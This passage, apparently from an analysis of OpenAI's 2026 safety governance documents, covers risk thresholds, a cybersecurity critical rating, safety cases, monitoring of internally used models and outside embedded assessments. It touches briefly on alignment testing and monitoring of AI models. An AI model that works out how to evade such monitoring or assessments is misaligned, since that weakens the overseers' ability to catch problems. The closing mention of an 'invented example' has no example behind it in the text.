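OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. Regulators can now enforce some of what OpenAI had promised voluntarily. The new framework counts a risk as serious if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than version 2's, which was thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also covers manipulation again, though OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no risk levels for it.

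OpenAI also promised to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It will publish material changes to this document, with reasons, within 30 days. That partly answers the complaint that OpenAI could rewrite its own rules, although the public learns of changes only afterwards. Other parts are as loose as before. OpenAI says only that it "may" consult outside experts, and it gives no number for an acceptable level of risk. Version 2 also stays in force, and OpenAI said it "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

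In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the new model Astra was the first to meet version 2's critical threshold for cybersecurity, and set out stronger safeguards. OpenAI used its discretion cautiously by giving its own model the most serious rating. But version 2 requires a halt to development only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it also decides when the halt can end.

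Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those in aviation, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) addressed the gap in the beta framework's deployment rule. It covers research, staff use and public release separately, and calls for alignment tests and close monitoring of the models that staff use.

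In the same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) gave the most direct answer to who outside the company could spot a mistake. It announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangements include secure work on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules for publishing findings. In the invented example, assessors with such access might catch a wrong rating before release, which the public could not do.
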